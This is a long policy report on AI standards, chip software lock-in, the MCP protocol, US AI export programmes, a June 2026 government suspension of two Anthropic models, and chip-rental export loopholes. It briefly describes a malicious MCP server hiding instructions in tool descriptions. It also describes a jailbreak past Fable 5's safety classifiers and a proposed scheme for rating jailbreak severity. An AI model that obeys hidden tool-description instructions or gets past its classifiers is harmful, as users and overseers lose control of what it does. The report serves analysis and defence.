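The Commission would probably do best to prepare specifications for a few uses where researchers already agree on good metrics, such as some kinds of medical imaging, and leave the general standards to the committee. It would have to start soon. If the standard on accuracy isn't ready by December 2027, a company that sells recruitment software will have to choose its own metric, test and pass level, and authorities in 27 countries will have to decide whether it chose well.

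## How compatibility and export packages tie the layers together

Companies can also set standards without a committee. If most developers write software for one company's chips, or connect their AI products through one company's protocol, others adopt the same design because it is the easiest way to reach customers. Such designs tie the layers together, since the choice of chip partly determines which software will run well. The United States and China now use this effect abroad by promoting their chips and models together.

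### What CUDA does

CUDA is the software that Nvidia released in 2007 for programming its chips. Someone who trains a model usually writes in PyTorch, an open-source toolkit, and may never write any CUDA. But when the program reaches a large multiplication, PyTorch calls a routine from one of Nvidia's libraries. Nvidia's engineers have tuned that routine for each generation of chip, for example by splitting the numbers into blocks so that thousands of small processors can work at once without waiting for memory. The routine is compiled into instructions that only Nvidia's hardware can run.

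The Paris company could copy its model's 400 billion weights to a rival's chips without changing them, but it could no longer use Nvidia's tuned routines or any that its own engineers had written in CUDA. Its engineers would have to rewrite these routines, check that the new versions gave the same results, and find out why some of them ran slowly.

Nvidia's licence adds a legal obstacle by forbidding users to reverse-engineer the output of its tools in order to run it on other companies' chips. Developers may still adapt their own source code, so the clause mainly affects software for running compiled CUDA programs on rival hardware.

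### What the alternatives achieve

AMD has made its programming commands very similar to CUDA's and offers a tool that automatically converts much of the code. In December 2024 the research firm SemiAnalysis compared AMD's MI300X with Nvidia's H100 on 16-bit multiplication. The MI300X reached about 620 trillion operations per second, compared with 1,307 trillion in its specifications, while the H100 reached about 720 trillion, compared with 989 trillion. SemiAnalysis blamed the result largely on AMD's software.

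The Paris company's training run would take 84 days on 10,000 H100s. Going by the specifications, the same number of MI300Xs should finish in 64 days. If training slowed down in line with the test, the MI300Xs would need 98 days. They would then have to rent for about 14% less than H100s for the run to cost the same, not counting the cost of converting the company's code.

That test is two years old, and AMD has improved its software since. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy up to six gigawatts of AMD chips. A customer of that size can spread the cost of conversion over far more chips than a small company can.

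Google doesn't need CUDA, because it designs its own chips, called TPUs, and the software for them. It trains its Gemini models on TPUs, and in October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of them. Huawei has built its own software, CANN, for its Ascend chips.

Developers sometimes publish what share of their chips' peak speed they achieved in training. The figures in the table come from Google's paper on PaLM, Meta's on Llama 3 and Huawei's on Pangu Ultra MoE.

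| Chips | Model | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| 6,144 Google TPU v4 | PaLM (2022) | 46% |
| 8,192 to 16,384 Nvidia H100 | Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 38–43% |
| About 6,000 Huawei Ascend | Pangu Ultra MoE (2025) | 30% |

The comparison is a little unfair to Huawei, because its model used only some of its parameters for each token, which makes it harder to use the chips fully. Still, the figures show that a company can train a large model well without CUDA if it controls both the chips and the software.

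Outside customers have found Huawei's chips harder to use. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run on Ascend chips and had gone back to Nvidia's for training, while still using Huawei's to run the finished model. Switching chips is easier for running a model than for training one, because running it needs fewer software routines and doesn't require thousands of chips to stay synchronized for months.

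Leaving CUDA should get easier as AI models do more of the programming. They are well suited to rewriting routines because a computer can check whether the new version gives the right answer and measure how fast it runs. But Nvidia can use the same models to improve its own routines.

### How an AI agent uses a tool

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is a common way to connect AI models to other software. For example, a hospital in Lyon could use a small program called an MCP server to connect its scan archive to an AI assistant, so that a doctor can ask the assistant whether a patient has had an earlier brain scan.

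The assistant's software connects to the server, and the two exchange the protocol version and features they support. The software then requests a list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and the inputs it needs, such as a patient number and a date range. The model reads the descriptions, chooses the search tool and fills in the inputs. The software may prompt the doctor for approval before sending the request. The server searches the archive and returns the results, which the model uses in its answer.

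Without a shared protocol, developers have to write a separate connection for each pair of products. Ten assistants and 50 tools would need 500 connections. With MCP, each product needs to support the protocol only once, so developers would write 60 implementations.

OpenAI adopted MCP, the protocol of its rival Anthropic, in March 2025, and Google and Microsoft backed it within about two months. By December, Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public servers and 97 million monthly downloads of the software kits for building with MCP. Automated systems account for some of those downloads, so the figure doesn't measure how many people use the protocol. Still, MCP became the usual choice in about a year, much less time than it took to write ISO/IEC 42001.

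That speed led to security problems. The first version didn't specify how a server should check who was connecting to it, and the developers added this four months later. In April 2025 the security firm Invariant Labs showed that a malicious server could hide instructions in a tool's description, which the model reads but the user often doesn't see.

Some of the protocol's technical details are also policy choices. The specification recommends, but doesn't require, that a person be able to refuse a tool request. A developer can therefore follow the protocol and let an agent act without asking anyone. If the agent is part of a high-risk system in the EU, the AI Act's rules on human oversight may require more.

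### Who decides about the protocol now

In December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. Sabbah and Uziel list Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Cloudflare among the Agentic AI Foundation's backers.

The transfer changed the protocol's ownership much more than its management. Anthropic gave up control of the name. The foundation's board, on which the largest paying members have seats, took charge of the budget and of admitting new projects. The protocol's maintainers still make the technical decisions. Anyone can propose a change, the core maintainers decide whether to accept it, and the lead maintainers, who came from Anthropic, kept a veto. Maintainers take part as individuals, and no company has a reserved seat among them.

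This arrangement mainly protects competitors. Google can build products on MCP without worrying that Anthropic will start charging for it. Hospitals and patients gain less, because they can comment on a proposal but can't vote on it, and no national body votes for them as one would at ISO.

In February 2026 NIST, whose advice is voluntary, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation to encourage industry standards and open protocols and to study the security of agents. The center had already asked the public how to secure them. Also in February, another NIST centre published a paper on agents' identity and permissions. In Lyon, for example, the archive's records should show that the assistant opened a scan on a particular doctor's behalf, not just that the doctor's account opened it.

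### What goes into an American package

President Trump ordered the American AI Exports Program in July 2025 to get other countries to use American AI. The administration now calls it the American SI Exports Program, because it calls AI "Super Intelligence". Under the program, a consortium of companies offers a complete set of products, which US officials promote to foreign buyers.

The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires each package to cover five areas: hardware (including cloud services), data preparation, models, security, and applications for a field such as health care. The lead company must be American and can't be the subsidiary of a foreign one. Foreign companies may join as other members unless they are based in or controlled from a "country of concern", a category that includes China.

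At least 51% of the value of a package's hardware should come from manufacturing in the United States. An American brand isn't enough to meet this target, since most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan. The Commerce Department can accept a package that misses the target.

The owner of a closed model must normally be at least 51% American. The Paris company's model would therefore not qualify unless the department made an exception for a package sold in France. But if the company published the weights, an American firm could adapt and support the model and include it in a package for any country. The department will not, however, accept open-weight models from Chinese developers.

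The packages can also spread American standards abroad. Officials assessing a proposal consider whether its security measures fit NIST's cybersecurity guidance or a comparable framework suited to the buyer's country. A foreign ministry that buys a package may therefore end up following NIST's guidance without having chosen it.

### Which deals exist

Companies submitted 78 applications by the end of June, three times as many as officials had expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). On 16 November the department named the first 33 consortia. They have only 19 lead companies, including Microsoft and IBM, because some companies lead more than one, according to Prokerala's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026).

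The department had hoped to decide within 60 days of receiving a complete proposal, but it took about four and a half months from the deadline to announce the list. Officials had warned in July that the Commerce and State departments were short of staff, which may help explain the delay.

The 33 selected consortia get help from American diplomats, faster review of their export licence applications and referrals for government finance. Selection did not come with a contract, and it does not guarantee a licence or a loan. Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for help with a single deal without covering all five areas.

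Critics doubt that this help will change much. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against using the programme to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. Salesforce, for example, which leads one of the consortia, told reporters that its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). If it sells to another government, nobody will be able to tell whether the programme made the difference. The call for proposals favours markets where American support could sway a buyer who is also considering Chinese technology, but it doesn't limit the programme to them.

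The large chip deals with Gulf states are separate agreements between governments. On 23 November the U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028 (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). Up to 100,000 are for Qatar's national AI company, and the other 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies run. The deal has conditions on physical security, remote access and customer checks.

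Earlier buyers accepted broader terms. In 2025 the United States approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips for two companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. According to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), the UAE agreed to remove Huawei equipment and to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over a decade.

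In March 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security withdrew a draft chip rule that would have extended such bargains to the rest of the world. Leaked accounts, which the Fudan article summarises, suggest that anyone buying more than 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have needed security promises from their government and a "matching investment" in American AI. Saif Khan, a former Biden official, objected that the draft's broad scope made it look like a way to gain leverage over allies rather than a security measure.

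### Pax Silica

The United States also wants its partners to protect the supply chain behind these packages. In December 2025 it founded Pax Silica with eight other countries to cooperate on minerals, chips and other parts of AI production. By June 2026 the group had 24 members, as IANS's *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026) reports. That month the State Department committed $50 million and announced the Pax Pass, a scheme to move valuable AI supplies between members more easily. It also announced the Foundry School, a training programme with Stanford University, according to IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026).

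Fewer countries have signed up to the part that might restrict trade. In November ten of them adopted the San Francisco Declaration on preventing the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and Britain. The Netherlands, home of the chip-machine maker ASML, had joined Pax Silica in June but is not among the ten. The declaration creates five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

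The countries that signed have not benefited equally. Qatar got its chip deal a week later, although the two governments may not have linked it to the signing. Three days after reports that Singapore had signed, the Bureau of Industry and Security made it one of five countries that need a licence for advanced American chips because of a high risk of smuggling. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they report their shipments. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Singapore more easily than a Singaporean one can, which gives local customers another reason to rent from the American company.

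### What China offers

China's offer consists mainly of open-weight models, domestic chips and training for foreign officials. The models have spread furthest because users need no contract or export licence. In September 2024 the Chinese government promised to hold ten AI workshops and seminars for developing countries by the end of 2025. These introduce officials to Chinese companies and to Beijing's ideas about regulation, but it is hard to tell whether they have changed any country's laws.

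Chips are the weak part. Jeffrey Kessler of the Bureau of Industry and Security told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and sell most or all of them in China. Qatar's deal alone has a higher limit. Huawei's production has probably grown since, but Chinese customers want more chips than they can get.

Washington has discouraged foreign buyers too. In May 2025 it warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate US export law. The following week a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI service that would run on Huawei chips and a DeepSeek model. Her office withdrew the statement a day later.

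### Does the supplier's country set the rules?

American officials often argue that the country whose technology the world uses will also set the world's rules. The chip deals are the best evidence for this. The UAE changed its telecoms equipment, and Qatar accepted customer checks, because they wanted a product they couldn't get in similar quantities elsewhere. Washington can also refuse the next shipment if either country breaks its promises.

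The argument is much weaker for models, because users can remove the censorship that developers build into them. Chinese developers do build some of Beijing's rules into their models. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did. The centre is part of the US government and has an interest in that result, but other researchers have found similar censorship. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided.

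Buyers also mix suppliers. In September 2025 a university and a technology company in the UAE released K2 Think, a reasoning model that they built from Alibaba's Qwen and ran on chips from the American company Cerebras. Two months later Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen as the basis for a new model for South-East Asian languages, after using American models for earlier ones. Both countries have since signed the San Francisco Declaration. Sabbah and Uziel write that many AI products combine infrastructure and models that different organisations govern.

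This makes it hard for any one supplier's government to control the result. The United States can decide who gets the chips K2 Think runs on, but it can't stop the developers from downloading Qwen. China can't withdraw Qwen from anyone who already has it.

Supplying the technology also gives a country little say over how products must behave in someone else's market. The stroke software in Lyon would still need a European certificate even if it ran on American chips and an American model. OpenAI and Google signed the EU's code of practice because they want European customers. Italy blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025 over its handling of personal data. A large market can set rules for technology it didn't build. Small countries have less of this power because a company loses less by leaving them.

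The claim is therefore mostly true of conditions on who may use scarce chips, but mostly false of rules about what AI products may do. Even the influence over who may use chips depends on the shortage. If Huawei or another supplier could offer enough good chips, along with software to replace CUDA, a country in Qatar's position could refuse the American terms and buy elsewhere.

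## One order across all four layers: the June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models

A closed model, unlike an open-weight one, stays on its developer's servers, so the developer's government can cut off users anywhere in the world by giving orders to one company. The US government did this in June 2026 with two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners who defend computer systems. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block apparent requests for help with hacking.

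### From a phone call to a shutdown

On Thursday evening Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and also sells its models. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m., cited a national security threat without giving details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

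The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any other country or to any "foreign person", as News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports. That term includes foreign citizens in the United States unless they have a green card or similar status. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., but Anthropic's older models stayed available.

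The models came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). His letter also covered those institutions' foreign employees, so a Canadian working for an approved American company could use the model, but a company in Canada could not. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. He withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

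### The dispute over the safeguards

Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would get the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief AI adviser, later wrote that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes a report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the technique. Nobody has published evidence for this, and Anthropic said officials never raised it.

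An official told Axios that the government was less worried about other companies' models because none was as capable as Mythos. This is probably the best argument for the order. Anyone who got past all of Fable 5's safeguards would have had a tool that Anthropic had kept from general release. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer at Centre Law Group finds the government's case persuasive because the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical merits later.

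Anthropic replied that nobody had got past all the safeguards. It said Amazon's technique made Fable 5 do routine defensive work that the classifiers block only as a precaution. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

The table lists the tests that Anthropic has described.

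| Who tested | What they tested | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic, before release | Fable 5's safeguards, for thousands of hours in total | No jailbreak that opened up a wide range of hacking tasks |
| Amazon | Fable 5's safeguards | One technique, which revealed several software flaws and, in one case, how to exploit the flaw |
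| Anthropic, after the order | Whether less capable models could do what Fable 5 did for Amazon | They could, including models from OpenAI and a Chinese developer |
| The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, after the order | The original safeguards and an improved version | Both "extraordinarily strong" |

Anthropic wanted the suspension lifted, so its account needs some caution. But it named the models it had compared, and both Amazon and the government had the report and could have disputed the comparison. The comparison is good evidence that Amazon's finding gave attackers little they didn't already have, but weaker evidence that Fable 5 was safe, because Anthropic expects someone to eventually find a jailbreak that works much more broadly.

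The government has been less specific about its own tests. Jeffrey Kessler of the Bureau of Industry and Security told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If Anthropic has reported the centre's view correctly, the centre thought the original safeguards were extraordinarily strong. That view is compatible with the order only if officials believed that a model this capable needed even better safeguards.

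### A law for goods, applied to an online service

Lutnick acted through an "is informed" letter, an order to a single company that takes effect immediately, without public notice or comment. The bureau had used such letters against suppliers of chip-design software in 2025.

He cited two legal powers, both described in the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Under the export regulations, the bureau can require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used this second power. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these powers, as the order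 did, to cover every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

Both powers depend on there being an export or transfer, and Anthropic had not given its users a copy of either model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things the government might have been trying to control:

- **The weights.** These fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But they stay on Anthropic's servers, so this reading would restrict only foreign staff who can get at them.
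- **The answers.** Some of these could count as controlled technology, such as instructions for building a tool for cyberattacks. This might justify blocking dangerous answers. It would justify blocking every answer only if the safeguards couldn't separate the dangerous ones.
- **Any use of the model.** The order had this effect, but it is the reading with the weakest legal support.

The third reading contradicts the bureau's traditional view of remote use, which it set out in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export law to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the bureau already had that power.

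The department could reply that access amounts to handing over the technology, because a foreign laboratory can collect a model's answers and use them for distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work out a program's source code from its object code, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code. If the possibility of extracting the technology doesn't trigger the rule there, it is hard to see why it should for a chatbot. The comparison is convincing for ordinary users but less so for a laboratory that collects millions of answers, though the government could restrict that laboratory without cutting off everyone else.

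Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible before the text of the letter was public. The Harvard essay, written with the text available, called the authority "novel and uncertain". The bureau's November rule on remote access doesn't settle the question, because it requires a licence for chips, not for using a model.

### Foreign staff, cloud services and customers

The order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees without green cards from using the company's best models. Rozenshtein warned that a control on foreign staff could exclude some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the safeguards. Lutnick's letter of 26 June restored these employees' access, but only to Mythos 5. For four days, they could legally use Mythos 5 but not the version with more safeguards.

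The order limited what cloud companies could offer on their chips, though it didn't restrict the chips themselves. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Anthropic's models, and their customers lost Fable 5 too. Some businesses may not have known they depended on it. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for internal tools that sent requests to the models automatically, and for outside services that might still be doing so. If a foreign contractor used such a tool, even inside the United States, the American company that ran it might be making an unlicensed export.

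Suppose the Paris company had used Fable 5 to turn its stroke software's results into written reports for doctors. It would have lost the model at about 4 a.m. on Saturday, Paris time, with no warning. Claude Opus 4.8 was still available, but as a medical device maker, the company would have had to check that the new model's reports were accurate before switching, and perhaps go back to its notified body.

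Nolan reports that Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, responded to the suspension by comparing AI to electricity and warning that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Al Carns, a British MP, said that British hospitals had been using Fable 5.

### Two missing standards

Anthropic might have kept serving Americans if there had been an accepted way to verify who its users were. An internet address shows roughly where someone is but not their citizenship, and a foreign passport doesn't show whether the holder has a green card. Even if an automated check had wrongly admitted only one in 1,000 of 50 million foreign users trying to log in, Anthropic would have made 50,000 unlicensed exports by the government's reading, each a possible violation. A technical standard could specify which documents to check and how many errors are acceptable, but only the government could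 promise not to punish a company for the errors that remained.

There was also no agreed way to decide how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how much more an attacker can do than with existing tools
- how many kinds of attack the technique helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack
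- how easily other people can find or obtain it

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. It might score higher on the third, because it seems to have needed little skill. Somebody would still have to decide how to combine the scores, and Anthropic's proposal doesn't specify what result would justify taking a model off the market. That choice depends on how much risk the public should accept, and the companies drafting the framework all sell models.

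Without such a standard, the two sides focused on the one technique they knew about. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks it in more than 99% of cases, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the result. That figure applies only to Amazon's technique and doesn't measure how well the model would resist others. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often, so they bear much of the burden of the compromise.

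### Who can review such an order?

A company that thinks a federal agency has acted without evidence can usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act. Congress largely removed that option for export controls. In *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State*, a 2021 case about files for 3D-printed guns, a federal appeals court held that Congress had effectively barred courts from reviewing the Commerce Department's decisions under the 2018 Act.

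A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the powers Congress gave the department. FedEx made both arguments against the export rules in 2019, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed its case in *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2020). But FedEx was challenging long-established rules, whereas the argument that using a model to answer questions does not export it concerns the limits of export law.

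Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that makes software for managing legal cases, lost access to Fable 5 and sued on 23 June. It employed developers in Canada, and argued that no export category covers access to a model in the cloud. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. No court ruled on whether the order was lawful.

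On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions about the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same abilities, and whether the department had followed the consultation process that they believed the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies. Kessler told the House committee in July that "is informed" letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. One company's request to ship a few chips can therefore get more government scrutiny than an order that cuts off millions of people. Kessler's answer also leaves some doubt about whether the 2018 Act required consultation, because Lutnick relied on its provision for emerging technologies as well as the bureau's power to send letters.

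### What the next developer can expect

The government showed that it can take a widely used model offline with one letter in less than five hours, even when the developer disputes the reasons. Other developers have to consider that when officials make requests. An executive order of 2 June invites them to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. The order rules out mandatory licensing, but Kessler told the committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials.

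Letting the government test a model before release may not protect a developer from a suspension order. Anthropic had done so with Fable 5, and a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved it. The order came three days after the launch.

The terms of the settlement are also vague. Lutnick's letter of 30 June cites Anthropic's commitments to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards and releases, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the detailed terms are secret, and that the department can reimpose the requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. The letter sets no criteria for doing so and provides for no hearing or appeal. The firm represented Legion and so had an interest in criticising the order, but these omissions are a problem for any developer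 that wants to know how good its safeguards have to be.

Anthropic and Rozenshtein both want Congress to create a proper process. Amodei had argued in an essay earlier that month that the government should be able to block dangerous models, provided there were protections against arbitrary decisions. Mayer Brown describes a more modest option, in which the bureau, on its own, publishes a temporary export category with technical criteria for the models that concern it. Developers could then check whether a model was covered before releasing it. But the bureau would still have to show that letting someone abroad use such a model is an export.

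## Gaps: how activity escapes from one layer to another

The legal dispute over Fable 5 was about whether someone who uses a model from abroad has received an export. The same question about chips left a gap in American export controls for four years. From October 2022, a company in Shanghai needed a licence to buy the best American AI chips, and normally would not have got one. But until November 2026, it could usually rent the same chips legally in Malaysia or Japan.

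### Why renting was legal

American export law mostly regulates things that move, such as a chip that is shipped or a file that someone abroad can download. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that selling computing capacity over a network fell outside the export rules, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A customer in Shenzhen could therefore log in to a data centre in Malaysia without this counting as an export, because the chips stayed where they were.

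Since November 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the delivery address is elsewhere (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, 2026). Suppliers therefore needed a licence to send such chips to ByteDance's own data centre in Malaysia, but a Malaysian company could buy the chips and rent them to ByteDance.

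Caijing's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, a Chinese business magazine article on the growing risks of renting computing power in Southeast Asia, lists three exceptions. A company on an American blacklist could not rent controlled chips without a licence, and nobody was allowed to use a shell company to deceive a provider about the customer's identity or to smuggle the chips to China. People in the industry told the magazine that many Chinese companies trained their models abroad and then ran them in China, where weaker chips were enough for that purpose.

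The bureau could have acted sooner by adding rental conditions to chip export licences. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) suggests that the US government may have had reasons not to. American companies earned money from the rentals, intelligence agencies might learn something about Chinese projects, and the government could threaten to cut off access later.

### How much computing Chinese companies rent

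Some of the known deals are large. According to Tan, INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for access to 15,000 B200s. In the summer of 2026 Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, said that Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, had used advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (China Money Network, 2026). *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by August the bureau was studying how Chinese companies legally rented chips abroad.

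Nobody has a reliable total for the computing power that Chinese companies can use remotely. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that they could use about 1.03 million H100-equivalents this way, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million, out of 2.8 million available to China altogether. An H100-equivalent compares a chip's peak 8-bit speed with that of an H100, so a B200 counts as about 2.3. The estimate came from a simulation that added up known data centres and allowed for undiscovered ones.

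*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates a lower and an upper limit. The lower is the total from reported deals, about 670,000 H100-equivalents, and the upper is the world's rentable supply, about 9 million, excluding what leading American AI companies use. King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower limit. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) cites an Institute for Progress estimate that rentals make up 23% of China's computing power in 2026 and could reach 32% by 2027. ChinaTalk's figures imply 37%.

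Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents for all the computing power smuggled into China through 2025. Estimates for the legal route differ, but even King's low figure is about that large, so the legal route was probably at least as important as the illegal one.

Chinese companies can probably use chips rented abroad for large training runs, although ChinaTalk doubts this because signals take time to travel between China and the data centre. The chips that train a model have to exchange data with one another constantly, but they can do so inside one building while engineers in China only send instructions and collect results. Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used data centres in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models.

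### Megaspeed

A rental company can also be a cover for smuggling, because it has a good reason to buy thousands of chips for a data centre near China. Megaspeed International, a company based in Singapore, supplies Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, which was generally legal before November 2026. American investigators suspect that it also sent advanced Nvidia chips to China.

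The US government has confirmed that it is investigating Megaspeed. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026), an Associated Press report, summarises a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments. Commerce opened an inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and Commerce agents checked Megaspeed's sites with Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

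Singapore has confirmed that it investigated possible false declarations about servers that passed through the country to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere. Malaysia is examining whether anyone re-exported chips from its territory.

None of this is a finding that Megaspeed broke the law. The American statement promises action over "any criminal conduct that may have occurred". *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites press reports that value the deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed at $12 billion and suggest that some of the chips may have reached China. The $12 billion covers all the deals, so it does not show how many chips were smuggled, if any were.

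The case has also become a dispute about how officials handled it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Commerce Department was late to restrict sales to Megaspeed, and President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to protect relations with China. House Democrats asked Lutnick whether anyone had halted the inquiry. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that the Justice Department's statement alleged no wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

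Even if all of Megaspeed's chips stayed in Malaysia, its customers in China still used them remotely. A successful smuggling prosecution would not have closed that gap.

### What the November rule requires

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 still regulates chips rather than computing services, but whether a licence is needed now depends on who will use the chips. Suppose the Norwegian data centre that serves the Paris company wants to buy 2,000 H200s and rent 800 of them to a company in Shanghai.

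The supplier has to ask whether the data centre will provide "significant compute" to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so 800 of them total about 12.7 million, and the supplier needs a licence if it knows about the plan. With 700 chips, the total would be 11.1 million and this part of the rule would not apply. The threshold is low compared with the Biden administration's abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, which would have allowed many countries 790 million TPP each over three years, or roughly 50,000 H100s, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025).

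Under the rule, a customer's nationality depends on where it or its ultimate parent company is headquartered. A Singaporean subsidiary of the Shanghai company therefore counts as Chinese, while the Paris company does not, even if half its engineers are Chinese citizens. The rule also covers indirect access, so the data centre can't avoid it by renting chips to a Norwegian reseller that it knows will give the Shanghai company access to them.

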